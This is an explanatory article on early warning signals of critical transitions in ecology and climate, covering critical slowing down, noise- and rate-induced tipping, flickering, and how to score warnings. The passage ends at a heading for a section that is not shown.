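# Critical transitions without statistical early warning, and false warning signals

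## Critical transitions and the signals said to precede them

A critical transition is an abrupt, large and often hard-to-reverse change of a system from one stable state to another. Ecologists apply the term to clear lakes that turn turbid and pastures that turn to bare soil. Climate scientists apply it to events such as the drying of North Africa, which changed from savanna with scattered lakes to desert about 5,000 years ago. Other researchers have extended it to epileptic seizures, asthma attacks and market crashes. The pressure behind such a change, such as nutrients washing into a lake, can build for years while the system looks much the same, so watching the system's state gives little warning.

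Since the 2000s, a number of ecologists, climate scientists and mathematicians have looked for early warning of critical transitions in the small fluctuations around a system's state. They use the term "warning signal" for a statistic, such as rising variance or rising autocorrelation (the resemblance between one measurement and the next), that they claim precedes a critical transition. These signals can fail in two ways. A missed transition is one that no warning signal preceded. A false positive is a warning signal that no transition follows, or one that arises by chance and not from an approaching threshold. Both failures stem from the theory behind the signals, which starts by comparing the system to a ball in a valley.

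### Stable states and the fold bifurcation

The position of a ball in a hilly landscape can represent the state of a system, such as the amount of vegetation on a pasture. The ball moves without momentum and comes to rest at the bottom of a valley, which represents a stable state. It rolls back after a small push, but a push over the ridge sends it into the next valley.

Changing conditions reshape the landscape under the ball. In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) describe this for a pasture under increasing grazing. With few animals, there is a single valley at high biomass. As grazing increases, a second valley opens at low biomass, so the pasture has two possible stable states under the same conditions. With still more grazing, the first valley flattens, and its floor and the ridge between the valleys move closer until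 they meet and the valley disappears. The ball then rolls into the other valley, the barren state. A bifurcation is the value of a slowly changing condition at which a stable state disappears or loses its stability. A fold bifurcation is the kind in which a valley floor and a ridge merge and vanish.

The model behind the picture dates from the 1970s and fits on one line:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c·x²/(x² + 1)

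Here x is biomass and c is the maximum grazing rate. The first term is growth, which falls to zero as biomass nears 10, and the second is what the animals eat. Biomass is at equilibrium when the two terms cancel. The vegetated equilibrium vanishes when c rises to about 2.604, and biomass drops from about 4.8 to about 0.4. Removing a few animals does not bring the vegetation back, because the barren equilibrium still exists at c = 2.5 and at c = 2. Grazing has to fall to about 1.79 before that equilibrium vanishes too and biomass climbs to about 7.7. Between the two thresholds, the state of the pasture depends on its history. Ecologists call this hysteresis, and it is why they worry about such transitions more than about smooth declines of the same size.

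### Critical slowing down

The flattening of the valley can leave a trace before the collapse. Let X be the distance of the system from its equilibrium. For small distances almost any system with a smooth valley floor obeys the same linear equation:

dX = −kX dt + s dW

The first term pulls the system back at a recovery rate k, which measures how steeply the valley curves. The second adds random shocks of strength s, where dW is a step of a pure random walk. Without shocks, a disturbance shrinks as exp(−kt), so it falls to 37% of its original size after a time 1/k.

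With shocks, two quantities follow in a few lines. Over a short time dt the pull shrinks the variance V of X by 2kV dt, while the shocks add s² dt. The two balance when 2kV = s², which gives

variance = s²/(2k).

For the autocorrelation, wait for a time lag D. A fraction exp(−kD) of today's deviation is still there, and the rest of the new value comes from shocks that have nothing to do with today's. Hence

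autocorrelation at lag D = exp(−kD).

If k falls from 1 to 0.1 while s stays the same, disturbances take ten times as long to die away. The variance rises from 0.5s² to 5s², and the autocorrelation at lag 1 rises from exp(−1) = 0.37 to exp(−0.1) = 0.90. Researchers use the term "critical slowing down" for this slowing of recovery as a system nears a bifurcation. At the bifurcation, k reaches zero and the variance given by the formula goes to infinity.

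How early k starts to fall matters a good deal for anyone who wants a warning. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, write the fold in a standard form with a parameter μ that reaches zero at the bifurcation, and the recovery rate in that form is 2√μ. Because of the square root, a tenfold fall in k needs μ to shrink to a hundredth of its starting value. In the grazing model the vegetated state, with shocks of constant strength, goes through these values:

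| Grazing rate c | Biomass | Recovery rate k | Variance (relative to c = 1) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.96 |

Raising c from 1 to 2 covers more than 60% of the distance to the threshold but increases the variance by only about two thirds, a change that a short or noisy record could easily hide. The last step, from 2.5 to 2.6, multiplies the variance by five. Autocorrelation rises more evenly.

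Variance can be a misleading signal because it depends on s as well as k. Doubling the strength of the shocks quadruples the variance even if the valley has not changed. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, consider this a current problem for field data because the weather that disturbs ecosystems is becoming more variable. Autocorrelation does not depend on s, but random measurement error lowers it. Both indicators can also fall as a transition approaches. This happens when changing conditions narrow the valley instead of flattening it, which steepens its walls and increases k. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that testing only for increases is not enough unless a model of the system gives the expected direction of change.

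### From a record to a signal

Analysts cannot observe k directly in a lake or a climate archive, so they estimate its trend from the fluctuations. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, set out the procedure and ran it on simulated data from the grazing model, where they knew a fold lay ahead. They raised c steadily from 1 to 2.677 over 1,000 time steps, with random shocks and measurement error. The pasture collapsed at about step 970, roughly 14 steps after c had passed the threshold.

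They kept the 970 points before the collapse and subtracted a smoothed version of the series to remove the slow trend, because a drifting average makes neighbouring points resemble each other whatever the recovery rate. The width of the smoother is a matter of judgement. A narrow one follows the data so closely that it removes the fluctuations of interest, and in their checks some narrow settings turned the rise in standard deviation into a fall.

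They then computed the lag-1 autocorrelation and the standard deviation in a moving window, which started with the first 485 points, half the record, and moved forward one step at a time to the end. This turned the single series of biomass into a new series for each indicator. The usual measure of how steadily an indicator rises is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. It compares every pair of time points, counts the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts those in which it is lower, and divides by the number of pairs. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 has ten pairs, nine rising and one falling, so tau is 0.8. Tau depends only on the order of the values, so an indicator that rises at every step has a tau of 1 even if it rises by only 1% overall.

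In the simulation, autocorrelation reached a tau of 0.944, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the indicator moves smoothly even when no transition is approaching, and a smooth random wander often produces a high tau. The 486 windows include only two that do not overlap each other. Standard significance tests assume independent points and so make the trend look far more certain than it is. Dakos and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 artificial series with the same short-term correlations as the real one but no approaching transition, and counted how often these gave a tau as large. The chance was 0.001 or less for autocorrelation and 0.8 for skewness (the lopsidedness of the fluctuations). For standard deviation, one of the two main indicators, it was 0.073, which narrowly fails the customary 5% test even though the simulation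 was clean, had nearly a thousand points and was built to contain a fold.

### The papers of 2008 and 2009

Physicists found critical slowing down in magnets, near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, before researchers began looking for warnings of critical transitions. The ecologist Wissel applied the idea to living systems in 1984. By 2006 Carpenter and Brock had shown that variance rose before a collapse in a model lake, but there was still no convincing case from a real record of a past transition.

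Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, examined eight geological records of abrupt climate shifts, including the end of the ice-free "greenhouse" Earth 34 million years ago, the ends of four glaciations and the drying of North Africa. They found rising autocorrelation before every shift, with tau between 0.17 and 0.83. In their tests with artificial series, only the three records with the most data, each with more than 450 points, showed trends that chance would rarely produce, and they wrote that about half of the eight trends might well be accidental. Taken together, the eight results still had a probability of only 0.003 under chance. The North African record had 40 points spaced almost a century apart, which they suspected was too far apart to capture the interplay of vegetation and monsoon. Spacing matters because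 if D is many times longer than the recovery time 1/k, the autocorrelation exp(−kD) stays close to zero even as k falls. The test was retrospective, using past data with a known outcome, and all eight records came from systems that did shift.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues made the idea famous with *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, published in *Nature* in September 2009. They reviewed climate shifts, fisheries, drylands, asthma, epilepsy and financial markets, and argued that the signals are generic because systems near a bifurcation behave alike whatever they are made of. If so, forecasters could do without detailed models, which do not exist for most ecosystems. The paper added skewness and flickering to the existing signals of slower recovery and rising autocorrelation and variance. Skewness appears because the system spends more time on the side nearer the other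 state, where the pull back to equilibrium is weaker. In flickering, shocks push the system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one.

They considered it an open question whether the signals would work in a climate or an ecosystem, although controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells had confirmed critical slowing down at bifurcations. They also listed ways the signals can fail. A rare extreme event can push a system out of its stable state with no gradual approach to a bifurcation, a record can be too short, and a change in outside disturbances can hide the signal or produce a false one. Even a true signal doesn't show when the transition will happen, since a shock will often tip the system well before it reaches the bifurcation.

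### Three routes to a transition

The mathematics of slowing down applies to systems that drift towards a bifurcation, but abrupt changes can have other causes. Ashwin and colleagues distinguish three types of transition. In a bifurcation-induced transition, changing conditions bring the system to a point where its stable state disappears or becomes unstable. In a noise-induced transition, a chance run of fluctuations pushes the system so far from its stable state that it does not return, even though conditions stay the same. In a rate-induced transition, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving stable state, and it leaves that state without crossing a bifurcation.

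A single system can combine these routes. Only the bifurcation route forces k towards zero, and even on that route the formulas for variance and autocorrelation hold only while conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Near a fold, recovery becomes so slow that any steady change is fast by comparison. This is one reason a system can stay near its old state for a while after passing the threshold, as the simulated pasture did.

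### How to score a warning

Judging whether a signal is useful requires testing it on many systems, some that tip and some that do not. The forecaster first fixes a rule, for instance that a tau above some threshold counts as an alarm. An alarm before a transition is a hit, no alarm before a transition is a miss, and an alarm with no transition after it is a false positive. The hit rate is the share of tipping systems that gave an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of non-tipping systems that gave one, so a study that contains only collapsed systems cannot measure it.

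The hit rate and the false-positive rate rise and fall together as the alarm threshold changes. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports results for a lax threshold of one standard deviation and a strict threshold of two. With the lax threshold, alarms came up to 16 days before the bifurcation, but more than half of them seem to have been of little use, since false positives ran above 50%. The strict threshold cut false positives to about 10% and still caught up to 65% of the collapses. A hit rate quoted without its false-positive rate is close to meaningless, because a rule that always sounds the alarm has a hit rate of 100%.

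The area under the curve (AUC) is one way to judge an indicator without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold is relaxed. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen system that tipped has a higher indicator value than a randomly chosen system that did not. Suppose three systems that tipped had tau values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three that did not had values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The tipped system has the higher value in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect indicator gives 1.

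Counting individual systems works for lakes, but it works less well for one fault line or one patient under continuous observation, where an alarm can be on for a minute or a month. The relevant figure in those cases is time under alarm, the share of all time during which a warning is in force. An alarm that switches on at random for 20% of the time will catch, on average, 20% of the events. A method that catches 70% of events with its alarm on 65% of the time is therefore barely better than chance, while one that catches 50% with its alarm on 5% of the time catches ten times as many events as a random alarm would.

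None of these measures gives the probability that a lake will tip after an alarm. Calculating that also requires the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole monitored population, with or without a signal. If 1% of 10,000 lakes will tip, and the indicator gives a signal for 80% of those and 10% of the rest, there will be 80 true alarms and 990 false ones. A lake with a signal then has an 80 in 1,070, or 7.5%, chance of tipping. The signal is informative because it raises the chance from 1% to 7.5%, but more than nine in ten alarms are false. With a base rate of 30%, the same indicator would give a 77% chance. For rare events, the false-positive rate matters most. Cutting it from 10% to 1% in the first example raises the chance of tipping after a signal from 7.5% to about 45%, while a perfect hit rate would raise it only to about 9%.

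Some medical researchers already report results in this form. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* compares the chance of a transition after a signal with the base rate, which was high in that group, at 32% for mania and 36% for depression. On average, the signals were better at indicating that a transition was coming than that none was. Autocorrelation and standard deviation should rise together under the linear model, but they seldom agreed, with an overlap of 28% for transitions to mania and 7% for transitions to depression.

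## Theory: transitions caused by chance

In a noise-induced transition, random shocks push a system out of a stable state while the system's underlying dynamics stay the same. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), the mathematical argument that tipping is predictable depends on an approaching bifurcation, so it does not apply to noise-induced transitions.

### Kramers' waiting time

Let U(x) be the height of the landscape at state x. The ball moves according to

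dX = −U'(X) dt + s dW

The first term is the slope with its sign reversed, so it moves the ball downhill. The second adds random shocks of strength s, as in the linear equation of the previous section. Suppose the ball lies in a valley with its floor at a, and a ridge with its top at b separates it from a second valley. The height of the barrier is ΔU = U(b) − U(a). The curvature U'' is positive at the floor, where it equals the recovery rate k, and negative at the ridge. The mean wait until the ball reaches the other valley is approximately

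2π/√(U''(a)|U''(b)|) · exp(2ΔU/s²)

This is Kramers' law, and it comes from chemistry, where the two valleys are the states before and after a reaction. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) traces the exponential part to van 't Hoff and Arrhenius. Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 added the factor in front of it, and a full proof for systems with several variables came only in 2004.

The standard example is the double well U = x⁴/4 − x²/2. Its valley floors, at x = −1 and x = 1, have height −1/4, and the ridge between them, at x = 0, has height 0, so the barrier is 1/4. The curvature is 2 at the floors and −1 at the ridge, so the factor in front of the exponential is 2π/√2, or 4.44. With s = 0.4, the exponent is 0.5/0.16 = 3.125 and the mean wait for a transition is about 101 time units. The wait is about 1,150 time units with s = 0.3 and about 1.2 million with s = 0.2. Recovery from a small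 disturbance takes 1/k, which is half a time unit in all three cases.

The formula is a weak-noise approximation that becomes exact as s goes to zero. It is accurate only when the barrier is several times higher than s²/2. For the double well, the next term in the expansion lengthens the predicted wait by about 12% at s = 0.4 and 7% at s = 0.3. The formula gives the mean time to complete a crossing. The mean time to reach the top of the ridge is only half as long, because a ball that has just reached the top falls back about half the time.

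Real shocks are often not strictly random. For example, the weather that disturbs lakes and oceans is chaotic. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends Kramers' formula to chaotic forcing, provided that the chaos is much faster than the system it disturbs.

### Constant risk and no trend

Berglund's review sketches a proof that also explains why there is nothing to detect. The proof divides time into blocks long enough for the ball to settle back near the valley floor after a disturbance. In each block, the shocks have a small chance p of carrying the ball out of the valley. If they don't, the next block starts from much the same position with the same p, so the number of blocks before an escape has the same distribution as the number of tosses before the first head, for a coin that lands heads with probability p.

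The risk per unit of time is therefore constant. At s = 0.4 it is about 1% per time unit, and the mean remaining wait is 101 units, even for a ball that has already stayed in its valley for 500. The waits vary widely, with about one in twenty shorter than 5 units and one in twenty longer than 300.

Until the system jumps, the variance stays near s²/(2k) = 0.04 and the lag-1 autocorrelation near exp(−2) = 0.14. Neither has a trend, because k and s are constant. Kendall's tau will still be high in some records, because estimates from overlapping windows drift smoothly. This happens about as often in systems that stay in the same state as in systems about to jump, so a high tau before a jump is a coincidence.

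The level of the indicators doesn't help much either. Autocorrelation is the same at s = 0.3 as at s = 0.4, although the mean wait is eleven times longer. The variance differs, but converting it into a wait requires the height of the barrier, and the record of a ball that has stayed near the valley floor contains little information about that height. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, conclude that analysts should not estimate the risk of escape from a single record that ends before the jump. Analysts need many runs of the system or a model of it.

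Someone who knows the landscape and the strength of the shocks can use Kramers' formula to estimate how often chance transitions happen, but not when the next one will come. Ashwin and colleagues cite a simple climate model by Sutera in which random shocks move the Earth between a warm and a cold state about once every 100,000 years, close to the observed average. The model did not explain why the observed changes were so regular. A constant risk produces irregular intervals, so matching the average is weak evidence that chance caused the changes. Whether the abrupt warmings within the last ice age were chance jumps is a separate dispute.

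### Why the escape itself is quick

The ball's climb is short even after an enormous wait, which leaves little time to see it. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) explain in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that, in a valley with a single floor, the mean wait for a deviation of size L grows like exp(L²/s²), while the excursion that finally reaches L lasts only about log(L/s), with time measured in recovery times. Going from L = 3s to L = 4s multiplies the wait by about 1,100 but lengthens the excursion only from 1.1 to 1.4 recovery times.

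A slow climb is very unlikely because the valley pulls the ball back the whole time, so the ball would need a long series of shocks in the right direction. A very fast climb would need exceptionally large shocks. The most probable climb is between these extremes. For a ball in a landscape, it follows the path by which the ball would roll back down, in reverse. It therefore takes about as long as rolling back from L to the ordinary range of fluctuations, which is about log(L/s) recovery times. In the double well at s = 0.4, the most probable climb from 0.2 above the valley floor's position to 0.2 short of the ridge takes about 1.9 time units, after a mean wait of 101. An analyst who measures once per time unit would have two data points from the climb.

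Those few points do look unusual. The steps mostly go in one direction, which increases both autocorrelation and variance, and Drake has argued that chance transitions can therefore be forecast. Boettiger and Hastings reply that the same pattern precedes any large deviation, even in a system with only one stable state. A climb of two recovery times would also leave too little time to act in a system that recovers within hours. It might be long enough in a forest that takes decades to recover from a disturbance, provided that someone could tell it from the many climbs that don't lead to a transition.

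### A barrier that shrinks slowly

Many real systems have both problems at once, with conditions drifting towards a bifurcation while shocks continue. Chekroun and Lucarini work through this case by tilting the double well:

dX = (X − X³ + h) dt + s dW

As h increases from 0, the left valley becomes shallower, and at h = 0.385 it merges with the ridge and disappears in a fold. Let d be the remaining distance to that threshold. Near the fold the recovery rate shrinks in proportion to d^(1/2) and the barrier in proportion to d^(3/2). Cutting the distance to a quarter halves the recovery rate but reduces the barrier to an eighth. The barrier also sits inside an exponential, so the risk of escape grows far faster than any indicator of slowing down. With s = 0.2, the left valley goes through these values:

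| Tilt h | Recovery rate k | Variance (relative to h = 0) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Mean wait before escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 13,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 350 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.43 | about 30 |

Between the first row and the third, the variance rises by half and the mean wait falls by a factor of more than 3,000.

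When h changes slowly, the chance of having escaped by a given time is 1 − exp(−H), where H is the risk per unit of time (one divided by the mean wait) summed up to that time. Suppose h rises steadily from 0 to the threshold over 10,000 time units. Half of such systems will have jumped by about h = 0.17, which is 44% of the way, and nearly all by 0.22. At h = 0.17 the autocorrelation has risen from 0.14 to 0.24 and the variance by about 40%. An analyst with one measurement per time unit would have some 4,400 by then, enough to detect rises of that size, but with 100 measurements random scatter would hide them. Even with the long record, the analyst could not tell from the gentle trend that the system was more likely than not to jump before the halfway point. Weaker shocks let the system get closer to the fold before it jumps. A slower change in conditions gives the shocks more time to cause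 a jump, so the jump comes at a lower h.

There is also a limit to how strong the signal can become. Once d falls to about s^(4/3), the barrier is no higher than the noise, and the ball leaves the valley before it has had time to explore it. Chekroun and Lucarini find that the recovery rate then levels off at a value of order s^(2/3) instead of reaching zero, so the variance stays finite. They regard this as the point after which fluctuations inside the valley can no longer be used to construct a warning. Kramers' formula breaks down here too. Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, point out that it gives a zero or infinite wait wherever a curvature vanishes, and they derive corrected versions for several such cases.

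Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, explain that the analyst needs a window of data long enough to show the trend, but the expected time before a transition gets shorter as the system nears the threshold. In some of their simulations, they had to leave out conditions close to the threshold because the system jumped before they could collect enough data.

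Their main result is that a transition is harder to detect in time when a system has many variables, as most do. A measurement then usually mixes the direction in which the valley is flattening with others that remain stable. Its variance is the sum of a part that grows near the fold, in proportion to d^(−1/2), and a part that stays constant. Suppose an analyst raises the alarm when the variance is 50% above its starting value. If the measurement contains only the critical part, this happens 56% of the way to the fold. If the stable part makes up nine tenths of the variance at the start, the critical part has to grow sixfold, which happens 97% of the way there. An analyst who ignores the stable part will also think the system is further from tipping than it is.

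They studied two other complications, inertia and shocks that are correlated over time ("red" noise). Strong damping in a system with inertia keeps the autocorrelation close to 1 from the outset, which leaves little room for a rise. Red noise makes the variance increase faster, but the estimates need longer windows, so the rise may be harder to establish. In all of these cases the signal does appear in the limit, provided the system has not already tipped.

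Chekroun and Lucarini also construct a system in which the indicators rise although no bifurcation is near. It has two linked variables with fixed recovery rates, and a changing parameter makes shocks grow for a while before they fade. As that parameter slowly increases, the variance rises by three orders of magnitude and the lag-1 autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, which looks more alarming than a real approach to a fold would. They propose a test that compares the observed recovery time with the one implied by the variance and the rate at which shocks supply it. In a system that behaves like a ball in a landscape, the implied time can never be longer than the observed one. If it is longer, the system recovers faster than its variance suggests, so the warning is false. So far they have validated the test only on linear systems.

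### Flickering

Strong shocks can also produce flickering, a different kind of sign. Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, studied this in a model lake that turns from clear to turbid as phosphorus flows in. They increased the inflow over 2,000 time steps, in 200 runs with weak shocks and 200 with shocks five times as strong. With weak shocks, the lake stayed clear until close to the fold, and the standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness all rose beforehand. With strong shocks, the lake began to flicker at around step 800. Until then, only the standard deviation had risen. Autocorrelation and skewness jumped after the flickering started, when the lake had already made its first visits to the turbid state.

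Flickering requires two stable states under the same conditions, and shocks strong enough to push the system across the barrier in both directions within the period of observation. The tilted double well with s = 0.2 and h = 0.2 jumps early but does not flicker, because the mean wait is about 350 time units for a jump to the right and around 100 billion for a return. In the lake model, the shocks were proportional to the phosphorus level, which made returns from the turbid state easier. Measurements also have to be frequent enough to catch short visits to the other state. In simulations of many linked patches of lake or land, strong connections between the patches suppressed local flickering.

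Flickering shows that a second state exists and that the system can reach it, but not that the present state is about to disappear. In their third set of runs, Dakos and colleagues held the inflow constant and increased only the strength of the shocks, and the lake still flickered. The ordinary double well at s = 0.4 keeps jumping back and forth indefinitely, about once every hundred time units. When the first jump does the damage, as when a species goes extinct, flickering gives no warning.

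Analysts can reconstruct the landscape from the visits, because a system spends more time where the ground is low. If the shocks have constant strength, the height at a state is proportional to minus the logarithm of how often the system is there. This method located both states in the model lake when conditions were well inside the range where the two coexist. Outside that range it could not clearly identify the second state, and with strong shocks it also produced valleys that did not exist. The researchers knew in advance that there were two states, an advantage nobody has with a real lake.

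Before Lake Erhai in China turned turbid, the variance in its sediment record rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell, which researchers interpreted as flickering. Flickering can lower autocorrelation in a coarse record, but usually raises it in a fine one. Because a change in either direction can fit flickering, the interpretation depends on direct evidence of two states in the data, and that evidence was weak at Erhai.

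## Theory: change that is too fast, and change the measured variable does not show

A chance transition has no trend before it because neither the landscape nor the shocks change. In a rate-induced transition the landscape does change, but the valley keeps its shape and moves sideways too fast for the ball to keep up. Warning signals can also fail when a valley is flattening, if the measured variable barely responds or the flattening comes too late and too fast to show a trend.

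### The critical rate

Ashwin and colleagues work through a simple case:

dx/dt = (x + rt)² − m

Here m is a positive constant and r is the speed at which conditions drift. Suppose the drift stops, so that rt keeps a fixed value λ. The right-hand side is then zero at x = −λ − √m, the valley floor, and at x = −λ + √m, the ridge. A small disturbance at the floor dies away at rate 2√m. Neither this rate nor the distance to the ridge depends on λ, so the system has a stable state however far conditions have drifted, and no bifurcation occurs.

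While the drift continues, the floor and the ridge both move towards lower x at speed r. Let y = x + rt be the position of the ball relative to the moving landscape. Its rate of change is dx/dt plus r, which gives

dy/dt = y² − (m − r)

If r is smaller than m, the ball settles at y = −√(m − r), a constant distance behind the moving floor. If r is larger than m, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the ball keeps falling behind, passes the ridge and runs away. The critical rate is therefore m, which is the speed at which the ball rolls down the steepest part of the valley wall, halfway between floor and ridge. The ball cannot keep up with a valley that moves faster than this.

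With m = 1, the floor is at y = −1, the ridge is at y = 1 and the recovery rate with the drift frozen is 2. At r = 0.9, the ball settles at y = −0.32, about a third of the way to the ridge, and stays there as long as the drift lasts. At r = 1.1, it has no resting point. Starting from the floor, it reaches the ridge after about 8 time units and runs off to infinity about one unit later. Four time units after the start, the ball is a third of the way to the ridge at r = 0.9 and halfway at r = 1.1, a modest difference in position even though only the second ball will cross the ridge.

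An earlier disturbance that pushes the ball toward the ridge can lower the critical rate. A ball that starts at y = 0.5, for example, runs away at any rate above 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Measurements near the valley floor can lead to an overestimate of the critical rate. An analyst who knew the recovery rate of 2 and the distance of 2 to the ridge, and assumed that the pull kept growing in proportion to distance, would estimate a critical rate of 2 × 2 = 4. The true value is 1, because the pull weakens as the ball nears the ridge.

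Some systems can tip this way even though they have only one stable state. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) describes a model of peat soil with a single stable state at every fixed air temperature. In the model, the soil releases its carbon in a sudden burst if the air warms too quickly.

### A surge in electricity demand

England came close to a blackout after a televised football semi-final in 1990. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain that the power grid's operators had prepared for high demand at the end of the match but had not foreseen extra time and penalties. When the match ended, the speed of the rise in demand, rather than its peak, left the operators too little time to react.

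They call this only "arguably" a rate-induced effect, and it is their interpretation of a near miss, not a measurement. Their evidence that a grid can fail in this way comes from a simplified model. The voltage followed its stable state when demand rose slowly to a level below the model's critical one, but the model ended in a blackout when demand rose to the same level at any of three faster rates.

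The same paper gives a test for whether a system is at risk, which compares the landscape before and after conditions change. If the new ridge lies beyond the old valley floor, so that a ball still at the old floor would now be on the wrong side, then some sufficiently fast change will tip the system. In the equation above with m = 1, this requires a total shift of more than 2. A smaller shift will not tip the system at any speed.

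Reversing the change can help. In the grid model, a fast enough fall in demand prevented the blackout. But reversal can itself cause a transition if it moves the landscape back faster than the system can follow. So managers who find they are close to a bifurcation can't assume that the fastest reversal is the safest.

### Whether the usual indicators give a warning

Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect the usual indicators to work for rate-induced transitions, which are often said to come without warning, but they made an exception for cases like the steady drift above. In the moving frame, the resting place is lost at a fold, with r as the changing condition and a recovery rate of 2√(m − r). If r rose slowly from 0 to 0.9, with m = 1, the variance around the lagging position would roughly triple and the lag-1 autocorrelation would rise from 0.14 to 0.53. The analyst would have to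 subtract the drift first, and a slowly increasing r is a special case. More often, a change in conditions begins, speeds up and ends.

Ritchie and Sieber studied a change of that kind. They used the same equation with m = 1 but replaced rt with a smooth S-shaped rise from 0 to 3 that is fastest at time 0. Without shocks, the system escapes only if their speed parameter exceeds 4/3. At that value, the landscape briefly moves at speed 3, three times the critical rate for a steady drift, and the ball barely fails to catch up because the fast phase is short.

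Ritchie and Sieber set the parameter to 1.25 and added weak shocks, and about 36% of runs escaped. Escapes were most frequent at about time 1.5, when the shift was almost over. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise at time 0, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards, so the warning would come too late if time 0 were the moment of tipping. Escapes come late because a ball that has fallen far behind ends up near the top of the ridge, where the ground is nearly flat, and stays there until shocks tip it one way or the other. The delay is longer when the shocks are weaker. Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the indicators can still give forewarning because both the signal and the transition are late.

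Even on this reading, the lead time is short, at 1.5 time units, or three times the frozen recovery time of 0.5. It also depends on when a run counts as escaped. Ritchie and Sieber counted a run only once it was well past the boundary from which it would run away without further shocks. Slyman and Jones (2023), in *Rate and noise-induced tipping working in concert*, recorded when runs crossed that boundary, in the same model at somewhat lower speeds. Their average crossing times lay between 0.3 units before time 0 and 0.7 units after it. An indicator that starts to rise at time 0 would be late for many of those runs.

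Ritchie and Sieber calculated the indicators from the probability distribution of all possible runs at each instant, which amounts to watching a very large number of copies of the system in parallel. Someone with one record needs a moving window, which would still be full of data from before the shift. The distribution also combined the 36% of runs that escaped with the 64% that did not, so the result does not show that the indicators could be used to distinguish the two groups. Ritchie and Sieber refute only the claim that the fluctuations never change, and only in a system with one variable.

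### Shocks below the critical rate

Their simulations also show that shocks can tip a system whose conditions change more slowly than the critical rate. Slyman and Jones studied this effect much further below that rate. At a speed of 1, three quarters of the critical value, and with shocks of strength 0.15, 193 of 3,000 runs (about 6%) escaped. The shocks could not have caused these escapes on their own, because with the landscape at rest, Kramers' formula gives a mean wait of more than 10¹² time units even at twice that strength.

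To compare the two cases, Slyman and Jones calculated how much the shocks must push against the landscape on the easiest route out. This amount is 5.33 in a landscape at rest, 0.68 at a speed of 0.5 and 0.054 at a speed of 1. The chance of escape depends on it exponentially, as the escape rate depends on the barrier in Kramers' formula, so a hundredfold reduction turns an event that would practically never happen into one that happens in a few per cent of runs.

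It is therefore slightly misleading to say that noise lowers the critical rate, because there is no new, lower threshold. Below 4/3, the chance of escape decreases smoothly with slower change, so a "safe" rate is one whose remaining risk somebody finds acceptable.

### A method that includes the driver

A warning based only on a system's fluctuations does not account for how fast the conditions driving the system change. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) includes the driver in the analysis. The method uses Koopman's theory, which describes a nonlinear system by the linear evolution of many functions of its state. The analyst fits a linear rule with a small number of patterns and uses its error in predicting the next step as the warning signal.

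Near a bifurcation, the error grows because shocks fade more slowly and a few patterns no longer describe the dynamics well. For rate-induced transitions, the analyst also supplies the driver, such as the inflow of fresh water into an ocean. The researchers prove that the error must then be large if the fitted rule does not capture how the stable state moves. The proof assumes that the rule captures the pull back to the stable state, and the researchers acknowledge that other things can also increase the error.

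They tested the method on four standard models, two with bifurcations and two with rate-induced transitions, and on a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. In the rate-induced cases, variance also rose in runs that didn't tip. The new indicator rose much more in runs that tipped than in runs that didn't, and it separated the two groups better than variance did, as measured by AUC. Results were also encouraging for five observed records, including the 1996 blackout in western North America, but a false-positive rate can't be estimated from a handful of records with known transitions.

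The most realistic test used ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same emissions scenario. The overturning weakened markedly in two runs and stayed relatively strong in eight. The new indicator rose earlier and more strongly in the two that weakened, with a marked rise around the simulated year 2150. With only two positive cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. The test was also retrospective, because the researchers chose sea ice flowing through the Denmark Strait as the driver after an earlier analysis of the same ten runs had linked it to the weakening. One of their measures of slowing down gave the opposite of the expected result, with the slowest pattern lasting longer in the runs where the overturning stayed strong.

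They acknowledge the main practical limitation. In the simplified ocean model, a rise in the indicator was hard to interpret without comparing it with runs that did not tip, and no such comparison is possible for the real Atlantic.

### Collapses that the measured species does not show

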